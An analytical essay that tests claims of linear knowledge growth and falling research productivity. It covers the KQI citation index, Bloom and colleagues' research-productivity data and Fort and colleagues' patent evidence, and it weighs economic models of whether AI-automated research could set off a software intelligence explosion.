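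Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023) calculated KQI for computer-generated random networks in *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time*, an earlier version of the study with most of the same authors. In one type of network, any two points were equally likely to be connected. In another, new points were more likely to attach to points that already had many connections, much as famous papers attract further citations. KQI grew linearly in both when the number of points grew exponentially.

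Wang and colleagues argue that getting the same result from such different networks shows that linear growth is a universal pattern in real networks, not a product of the index's design. They then question whether a technological singularity is near. The 2024 version does not include the simulation.

But the simulation gives more support to the opposite reading. A random network contains no discoveries. If KQI grows linearly even there, then its linear growth in the real literature can't show that knowledge has grown linearly, because the index would probably produce much the same line for any network of this kind, whatever the papers contained. This inference from the group's own simulation would fail if someone showed that networks with the same size and citation habits, but different amounts of discovery, give different curves.

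KQI does not grow linearly in every network. Wang and colleagues also arranged points in a ring, connected each to its nearest neighbours and then rewired some of the connections at random. When they rewired so few that the ring stayed nearly regular, KQI grew much faster than linearly, though they show that it can never outgrow the network. The linear growth in the real literature therefore indicates that scientists' citations resemble a random network more than a regular one. It does not support the claim that KQI measures knowledge. In a nearly regular ring, most papers cite only the few published just before them, and such a literature would hardly contain the most knowledge possible.

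An earlier calculation by Fu and colleagues helps explain the simulated lines. They derived that, in a network that grows by preferential attachment, KQI rises with the network's size raised to the power 1/(m + 1), where m is the average number of references per paper. With ten references, this is the eleventh root. A literature that doubles every 15 years grows tenfold in 50 years, but the eleventh root of its size rises by only 23 percent, along a curve that looks almost straight. The formula includes the network's size and the average number of references, but no measure of discovery.

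Longer reference lists seem to matter a lot in practice. *Revisiting Network Value* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives yearly figures for the literature in the Deep-time Digital Earth database.

| Year | Papers | Citation links per paper | KQI | KQI gained in the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 268,631 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1950 | 321,468 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1960 | 400,772 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
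| 1970 | 541,043 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 716,445 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1990 | 970,066 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 1,303,786 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| 2010 | 1,824,318 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | 3,148,739 | 73.3 | 28.8 | 4.7 |

KQI has grown very steadily since 1970, by a little over four units per decade. Its growth was accelerating before that, and KQI more than tripled between 1940 and 1970. A straight line therefore fits the last 50 years of the series much better than the whole series.

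The figures also rule out the simplest version of the rival reading, in which KQI is the logarithm of the number of papers. The number of papers grew 2.4-fold between 1970 and 2000 and again between 2000 and 2020, so KQI would have risen by about 1.3 bits each time. It rose by 12.8 and then by 9.0. The rest most likely comes from the number of citation links per paper, which rose eighteenfold after 1970, because longer reference lists raise KQI even when nothing else changes. Authors may cite more because they build on more earlier work, because search engines make it easy, or because reviewers ask for it. Databases may also record more of the references in recent papers.

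KQI's developers defend the index by reporting that it correlates with the influence of classic papers and picks out the work of Nobel laureates. This is good evidence that KQI can rank papers within a network. But a forecaster needs a total that means the same in 1970 as in 2020, and no ranking can provide that. The totals can drift while the ranking stays correct, as when a school ranks its pupils correctly every year but its grades rise for decades.

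### The time taken to prove conjectures

Kang and Fu offer a second test that does not use citations. A mathematical conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, and the years between its formulation and its proof roughly indicate how long understanding takes to become mastery. Using a Wikipedia list and expert advice, they collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and averaged the waiting times for each of the 32 years in which at least one proof appeared. Four statistical tests showed no significant trend, and Kang and Fu conclude that people have been acquiring knowledge at a steady pace.

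The averages are too erratic to support so firm a conclusion. The 1990 average is three years and depends on a single conjecture. The 1998 average is 221 years, because one of that year's two conjectures was Johannes Kepler's, from 1611, about the densest way to stack spheres. With 32 numbers that vary this much, an analysis could easily miss even a substantial trend.

The list also includes only conjectures that have been proved, so it leaves out those still open, which may be the hardest. A conjecture from 1990 could enter the list only if someone proved it within about 30 years, while one from 1850 could have taken more than 150. A standard remedy is to include the open conjectures and record how long each has lasted so far, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

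A steady waiting time also doesn't show how much mathematicians prove. If they had proved one conjecture a year in the 1970s and 100 a year today, each after a 40-year wait, the average wait would be the same. The number of proofs per decade is more informative. Kang and Fu's list has ten in each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, 19 in the 2000s and nine in the 2010s. Apart from the 2000s, the counts are nearly constant, which supports linear growth better than the waiting times do. But the list covers only problems famous enough for Wikipedia or for the experts, and it leaves out nearly all the theorems that mathematicians prove.

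The last proof on the list dates from 2021, before AI systems began to prove open conjectures. Waiting times would be a misleading measure of progress since then. If a machine proved 20 century-old conjectures in one year, the average wait for that year would rise sharply, and by this measure mathematics would seem to have slowed down.

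## The view that each researcher now produces less progress

Kang and Fu think the knowledge gained per paper may be falling, but that can happen simply because researchers write more papers. Economists who study growth usually compare research effort with a measure of progress, such as crop yields, rather than count papers. They have mostly found that effort has grown enormously while progress has continued at roughly the same pace or slowed.

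The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper of the same title gives the same figure and explains the method in detail.

### Progress per effective researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a ratio:

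research productivity = growth rate of an outcome ÷ effective number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and 4,000 researchers later raise them at the same rate, research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Many models of economic growth, including the 1990 model for which Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize, assume that this ratio stays constant. In such a model, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at the same rate forever, and a permanent increase in their number permanently raises the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

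Measuring progress as a growth rate makes the test demanding, because researchers who add the same number of bushels every year count as less and less productive. Bloom and colleagues grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, not the number actually employed. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers both times, even if half the money goes on equipment.

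Adjusting the spending for inflation alone would be misleading. Wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so the same team costs more in real terms every year, and research productivity would appear to fall even if a constant number of people kept growth steady. Dividing the spending by wages avoids this problem. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, if they earn less.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

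For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. In the table, the crop figures count only research on improving seeds, and the disease figures measure effort by the number of published clinical trials.

| Outcome | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
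|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
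| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Sales of 149 listed firms | 1980–2015 | 14-fold | 40-fold |

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from increased research effort. Research productivity is economic growth divided by research effort, so the 23-fold rise in effort would have cut it 23-fold even if growth had held steady. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. At this rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

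The chip result is the most convincing, because engineers agree on what a transistor is and the growth rate was steady, at about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. They used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, and the fall in research productivity ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on the method. Counting only Intel would have given 347-fold, but Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so counting it alone exaggerates the growth in effort, as a narrow count does in Erdil and colleagues' chess example.

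The crop results also depend on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and herbicides, the fall in research productivity shrank from 52-fold to 12-fold for corn and became a rise for cotton.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by drugs approved and years of life saved, so the falls in research productivity there do not come from measuring growth in percentages. For each published cancer trial, the years of life saved per 100,000 people dropped from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which suggests that a field can get easier before it gets harder. The size of the fall also depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Counting all published papers on cancer instead of trials reduces the fall from nearly 5-fold to 1.2-fold. Bloom and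 colleagues used papers here as a measure of research input, although many people treat them as output.

The data on firms are broader but weaker. Sales can grow or shrink for many reasons besides new ideas, and firms tend to grow more slowly as they become older and larger. A sample that follows the same companies for four decades will therefore show slower growth even if their researchers are as inventive as ever. But the pattern is not limited to the United States, since Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund also found it in Chinese and German firms. He also finds considerable agreement about the data, though people disagree sharply over whether the data mean that ideas are harder to find.

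### Why research productivity might fall

The simplest explanation is the fishing-out effect: researchers find the easier ideas first, and each further advance takes more work. Bloom and colleagues express it with an equation:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. Each time technology doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the US economy, so a doubling of total factor productivity raises the required effort more than tenfold. For chips, β is only 0.2, so a doubling of density raises the required effort by about 15 percent. Research productivity in chips fell so far because density doubled more than 20 times.

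In this model, adding researchers speeds up growth at first, but the speedup fades as technology advances. If the number of researchers suddenly became ten times what it would have been, and stayed that way, technology would eventually be about twice as advanced as otherwise with β at 3.4, and 100,000 times as advanced with β at 0.2. Forecasts of automated research therefore depend heavily on this exponent, and we can infer little about AI from a figure for the whole economy.

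Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that the equation can fit any record of effort and growth if β can differ by industry and period. They are right that a good fit is not evidence of fishing-out. β summarises how much harder growth has become, and its value would be the same if badly run laboratories were the cause.

The stepping-on-toes effect occurs when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, for example by racing to the same discovery, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many new ideas. Economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. When Bloom and colleagues used a power of three-quarters, they found that research productivity in the US economy halved every 17 years instead of every 13. Duplication therefore explains only part of the fall,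 unless it is much worse than they assumed. The distinction matters for forecasts because duplication limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can do at once, while fishing-out slows them only as they make progress.

Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones among Bloom's coauthors, offered a further explanation in a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, people must learn more before they can add to it. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing. Specialisation connects the two findings, because a person who can't master a whole field can learn a narrow part of it but then needs colleagues who know the other parts.

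On this account, good ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but people spend more of their careers preparing to find them. The evidence on ages and teams fits well, although Fort and colleagues note that Jones used a model to connect it to economic growth and did not test that connection in the data. The burden would be lighter for AI systems doing research, because a developer can copy a system with everything it has learned, while each person has to learn a field from the beginning.

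Unlike these accounts, Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) argues that the way people organise research may have made us worse at finding ideas. The essay describes how industrial laboratories gave way to universities, where careers depend on publications and citations, and it cites studies in which grant applications take up nearly half of scientists' time. Housing costs also keep people out of the most innovative cities. These are plausible reasons for some of the decline, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of an 18-fold or 41-fold fall they could explain. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes, a decline in publicly funded basic research and a shift by established firms towards research that protects their market position.

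### Objections to total factor productivity

The figure for the US economy depends on total factor productivity, which reflects many things besides ideas. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes much of the slowdown since 2000 to causes with little or no connection to technology, such as consumers spending more on services and workers moving less between regions. If Vollrath is right, that part of the slowdown is not evidence that researchers have become less productive, and hiring more of them would not remove its causes.

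But this does little to support the assumption of constant research productivity. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold fall, so correcting for the slowdown would still leave a fall of about 23-fold. If new ideas improved technology by 1 percent a year in the 1930s, then with constant research productivity they would now have to improve it by 23 percent a year, and nearly all of that improvement would have to be missing from the statistics.

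Guzey and Rischel, in a 2021 critique that Clancy summarises, reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. They argue that technological progress consists mostly of new kinds of technology. People invented the car instead of breeding faster horses, and the telephone and the internet made many journeys unnecessary. Each technology may get harder to improve while new ones more than make up for it. If they are right, studies of a single technology, such as corn or transistors, miss most of the progress, and extra researchers could still achieve a great deal by opening new fields.

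Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of this. They measured years of life saved, which should reflect every new kind of treatment, from chemotherapy to gene therapy, and found that research productivity still fell. But their evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that all the additional researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new kinds of product as productively as before. They consider this unlikely because no existing growth model predicts it. That is a weak reason, since the models may be wrong. Counting researchers by type of work would be a better test.

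### Less able researchers

The number of researchers has grown so much that their average ability may have changed. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) modelled how workers choose between research and other jobs, and combined this with earnings data. Their results suggest that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially as the profession has expanded. They conclude that much of the fall in research productivity is a temporary effect of that expansion, and that the fall overstates how quickly knowledge becomes harder to produce.

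Bloom and colleagues would reply that they already allow for this by dividing spending by wages, so that a less able researcher who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. This adjustment works if pay reflects ability. But employers may have to pay more for the same ability to attract people from other professions, and then spending rises faster than the talent it buys. So the adjustment probably captures only some of the effect.

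If Ekerdt and Wu are right, the loss ends when the share of the workforce in research stops growing. Forecasters would also have reason to expect more from artificial researchers than Bloom's figures suggest, because the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. The copies may still duplicate each other's work, however.

### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so they cannot distinguish a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses seeds as an example. If laboratories develop better varieties but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the researchers appear to have failed.

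Fort and colleagues separated the two steps by using patents to measure ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. The basic puzzle also appears in these records, where research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

Fort and colleagues found no general decline in firms' ability to turn research into patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half. Because many patents are trivial, they also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, though breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then partly fell back. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.5 percent more patents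 in the late 1970s and nearly 5 percent more by the 2010s.

The choice of firms explains part of the conflict with earlier work. Among listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues studied, patents per research dollar ended the period lower than they began, but those companies' share of US patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent. Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms were obtaining fewer patents than their research effort would predict. They found a clear long-term decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those was the most direct version, which relates ordinary patents to research spending.

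The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker over five years. In 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The decline appears in the growth that remains after accounting for patents and for firms' size and age. That remaining growth has fallen since the early 1990s.

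In the 2026 version of the study, firms' own patents are associated with at least as much growth in sales per worker as before, but something common to all firms has weakened. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less from one another's ideas, but they did not measure this. The 2026 result differs from the popular version of the argument. Asterisk, discussing the April 2025 version, reported that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen and concluded that markets now reward innovation less.

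These results are also hard to use against Bloom and colleagues because the two steps use different units. The first counts patents, while the second relates growth to the percentage increase in a firm's stock of patents. Ten new patents increase a stock of 100 by 10 percent but a stock of 1,000 by 1 percent. Even if both relationships held steady, ten patents from the same research budget would go with a tenth as much growth at the larger stock, which is the pattern Bloom and colleagues describe.

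Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research spending predicts more patents in their data but does not guarantee faster percentage growth in patents. They add that the total US stock of patents has been growing faster. But research productivity in Bloom's sense would have held steady only if the growth rate of the stock had risen in proportion to research effort. Their study is therefore good evidence that researchers still produce as many patents per dollar as they used to, but much weaker evidence that a given amount of research still produces the same percentage growth.

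Fort and colleagues argue that if patents had become less valuable, their link to growth would have weakened. But a patent that blocks a rival can increase its owner's sales without adding any useful idea. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025) found that market leaders' patents bring in more revenue than their new products can explain, and that these patents are associated with less innovation by competitors. If blocking patents have become more common, a firm's patents could still predict its growth while growth across the economy slowed, which is what Fort and colleagues observe.

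### Whether more researchers would raise growth

Fort's coauthor Nathan Goldschlag and Ozimek apply the findings to the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses". They argue that if Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause of slow growth, the remedy is more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If the obstacle is elsewhere in the economy, millions of artificial researchers might produce many inventions without a productivity boom.

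They suggest possible obstacles: ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, slower labour force growth may have reduced the number of start-ups, and large companies may use political connections to hold back competitors. Asterisk cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Stronger competition might correct this shift, but more inventions would not.

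These obstacles matter less where researchers can use their own results. Slow adoption by other firms can explain weak growth in the economy, but it doesn't explain the chip result well, because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors on the chips themselves. An AI company that discovers a better training method can use it in its next model without waiting for anyone else.

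## Two opposed forecasts of automated research

If AI systems do an AI company's research, a better training method also improves the systems doing the research, and they may find the next improvement sooner. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes two possible outcomes, using terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a "foom", a given percentage improvement in AI software raises later research output by a larger percentage and progress accelerates, while in a "fizzle" it raises output by a smaller percentage and progress slows down.

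Most attempts to predict which will happen start from an equation introduced in 1995 by the economist Charles Jones, who also cowrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

### How research effort produces ideas

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In forecasts about AI, it usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, R is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

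The exponent λ (lambda) represents the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make progress about 1.7 times as fast. β (beta) represents the fishing-out effect, as it does in the growth equation that Bloom and colleagues use. Dividing this equation by A and setting λ to 1 gives theirs. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

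When people do the research, R grows for reasons outside the equation, such as larger populations and budgets. In the long run, that growth limits how fast technology can grow.

### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Writing R = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting it into the equation gives

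dA/dt = δk^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δk^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether progress accelerates depends on the exponent λ − β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. When λ is 1, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares what each round of progress yields with what the next one requires, and r is above 1 when the yield is greater.

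The weakest step is R = kA. It works well for gains in efficiency, because more efficient software means more copies can run. GovAI, which derives the condition this way, also applies R = kA to gains in capability, where the systems do better work. This requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains, which GovAI calls potentially questionable.

When λ = 1, each doubling of AI labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

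| r | β | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | × 0.84 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | × 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | × 1.26 | 3 weeks | 2 years 2 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the first case, where progress fizzles, AI achieves this in 12 years. In the third, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the equation gives infinitely many in about 29 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because something would slow the real process first.

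### Why falling research productivity does not settle the matter

Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere, but this does not rule out acceleration. Research productivity falls as technology advances whenever β is above 0, but a fizzle requires β to be above λ.

Past growth rates give different values of r for computer chips and for the US economy. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio r = λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so r was about 5. In the US economy, effort grew about three times as fast as technology, so r was about 0.3.

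Research productivity fell in both cases, but they are on opposite sides of the threshold. The research effort needed to keep chip density doubling at the same rate rose about 18-fold, while density rose more than a millionfold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to density, the industry would have had far more than it needed to maintain that pace.

Chips can't do research by themselves. GovAI also points out that Bloom's figures for effort include spending on equipment, and that r is lower when only labour increases. The figure of 5 therefore isn't an estimate for AI, though it shows that falling research productivity is compatible with acceleration.

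The writer Holden Karnofsky accepts the same evidence on human research but thinks advanced AI could cause an explosion in innovation. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, he argues that stagnation is the normal outcome because the number of people with a chance to innovate can't keep growing fast enough, a limit that advanced AI would remove.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

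Eth and Davidson begin with the size of the workforce. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. In March 2025, they estimated that the computers needed to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

Eth and Davidson concede that the first systems able to do every task in AI research may be expensive to run. If a system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But they expect the cost to fall quickly, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This estimate is a compromise between two figures for language models. Training efficiency has doubled about every eight months, not counting improvements that developers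 make after training, while the cost of running a model has halved about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware. They guess that with so many extra researchers, the doubling time might drop to a month or two.

A larger workforce explains a burst of progress, but sustained acceleration requires r above 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that experts disagree because they lack strong evidence, as the work so far has relied on flawed data and models.

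GovAI calculates how quickly progress might accelerate. It sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Under these assumptions, each doubling raises the growth rate by 31 percent, and after about 17 months AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is now.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. But the result does not depend much on λ. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The result depends more on whether r stays at that level and whether computing power or data runs short.

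The calculation also leaves out the initial jump in the workforce, which could be very large. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than present ones. It divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a task that would take a human one working day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

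A workforce of copies is less useful if the copies can't do every task. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Radford. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and also become cheaper to run. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only takes on more tasks, the same computers have to be shared among them. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

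An explosion could also be fairly small. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 percent chance, roughly, that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably bring a century's worth of progress in technology as a whole within ten years, once it can do almost all the thinking that research requires. This doesn't require r to be above 1. Their figures, from Bloom and colleagues, imply an r of about 0.3 for the whole economy. The acceleration comes from outside the equation, as more computers and better AI models supply ever more research effort.

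They calculate the effort required as follows:

1. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. After a century, it is about three and a half times as advanced.
2. To make progress ten times as fast, effort must immediately rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The factor is more than ten because of the stepping-on-toes effect.
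3. Ideas then also become harder to find ten times as fast. To keep up, effort must grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, which is a 29-fold rise over the decade.
4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of about 620 times.

The third step understates what is needed. Growth of 4 percent a year compounds to a 50-fold rise over a century, so fitting that rise into a decade takes growth of 48 percent a year. The total then comes to about 1,100. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round figure of 1,000 later.

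They expect AI to supply far more than that. They estimate that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models has grown 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would let the number of artificial researchers grow 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback loop, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Even at that rate, research effort grows ten-millionfold in a decade, which the equation converts into more than 300 years of progress.

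The requirement is so far below the forecast supply that an error in the first calculation hardly matters. The more serious doubt is whether the equation still works for numbers this large. GovAI notes that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for a sudden, enormous increase in research labour.

### Arguments from diminishing returns

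In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim needs very strong evidence because growth would have to stay extremely fast for a long time. He recalls a 1960 model in which continued growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

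Thorstad mainly argues that ideas become harder to find. The US regulator approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. He grants that AI systems would bear the burden of knowledge more easily than people. But he describes fishing-out as "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would affect AI systems too. Even slightly diminishing returns would become a large obstacle over many cycles of self-improvement.

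Thorstad is right that replacing the researchers would not make the problems easier. But the number of artificial researchers also compounds over those cycles, and he doesn't show that difficulty would grow faster. Chip research also became harder, but r was still about 5. To show that AI progress must slow down, he would need evidence that β is larger than λ for AI software.

His warning against extrapolation is more convincing. GovAI agrees that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach physical limits, but says nobody knows how far away those limits are. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI can still improve a lot before reaching them. By their rough estimate, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

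Thorstad also replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person let him design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The objection is strong against Chalmers but weaker against Eth and Davidson, who use measurements from several areas of AI over about a decade.

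He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat efficiency as a measure of intelligence. But a software intelligence explosion could start without a leap in intelligence, since more efficient software also allows more systems of the same intelligence to run.

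Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an earlier argument of this kind in a 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need to go further, and called this the "complexity brake". They expected it to slow research on the brain, which they thought AI with human abilities would depend on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be much simpler than its finished wiring, because the genome can hold only limited information. Developers have since built very capable AI without a detailed theory of human thought, so the brake applies less to building AI than Allen and Greaves supposed. It could still slow AI systems used to study cells or brains.

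Wang and colleagues used citation data in their 2023 study of the knowledge quantification index to argue that the idea of an approaching singularity "must be reevaluated" because the index grows linearly. This doesn't follow even if the index measures knowledge correctly, because that linear growth occurred while the literature took about 15 years to double. Suppose that each doubling adds one unit of knowledge, as in Rescher's law, and that AI multiplies the literature a thousandfold in a decade without lowering its quality. Knowledge would then grow by about ten units in ten years, as much as in the previous 150.

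A record of linear growth is better evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of knowledge, each addition is a smaller percentage of the existing total, and the feedback eventually becomes too weak to sustain the acceleration.

### Experiments and physical work

Research also requires laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to run, and extra thinking may not make up for a shortage of them. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70 percent in research effort, roughly labour's share of research spending, and hold physical inputs constant. They conclude that AI research effort might have to rise 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises a thousand times more than that.

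But in their formula, enough thinking can always compensate for a lack of equipment. Thorstad gives an example in which it can't. If only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. A century in a decade is a tenfold acceleration, so if research were like this, even unlimited AI labour would only approach it. If three-tenths could not be sped up, the limit would be just over threefold.

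MacAskill and Moorhouse have three replies:

- Total progress is an average across fields. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, they think, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology could supply a century's worth.
- AI could make much better use of each experiment. It might spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most informative ones and analysing the results, and robots could later run many more of them.
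- Developers could train AI systems specifically for science, which evolution never did for human brains. One system could master many fields, or work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

The first reply is the weakest because it depends on how much weight each field gets in the average. Mathematics is already moving much faster than before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced, many with proofs that a computer can check. But new theorems will not necessarily make clinical trials shorter. The second reply is better, since researchers often run experiments that turn out to be uninformative, but no one has measured how many of them better planning could replace.

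MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable model, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In it, AI researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, and the remaining work increasingly consists of waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. A ten-millionfold increase in researchers then raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5 percent a year to about 20 percent, roughly 13 times as fast. That is still more than they need to make their case, but this version leaves out the fishing-out effect, and they admit that their case is no longer clear once they include it.

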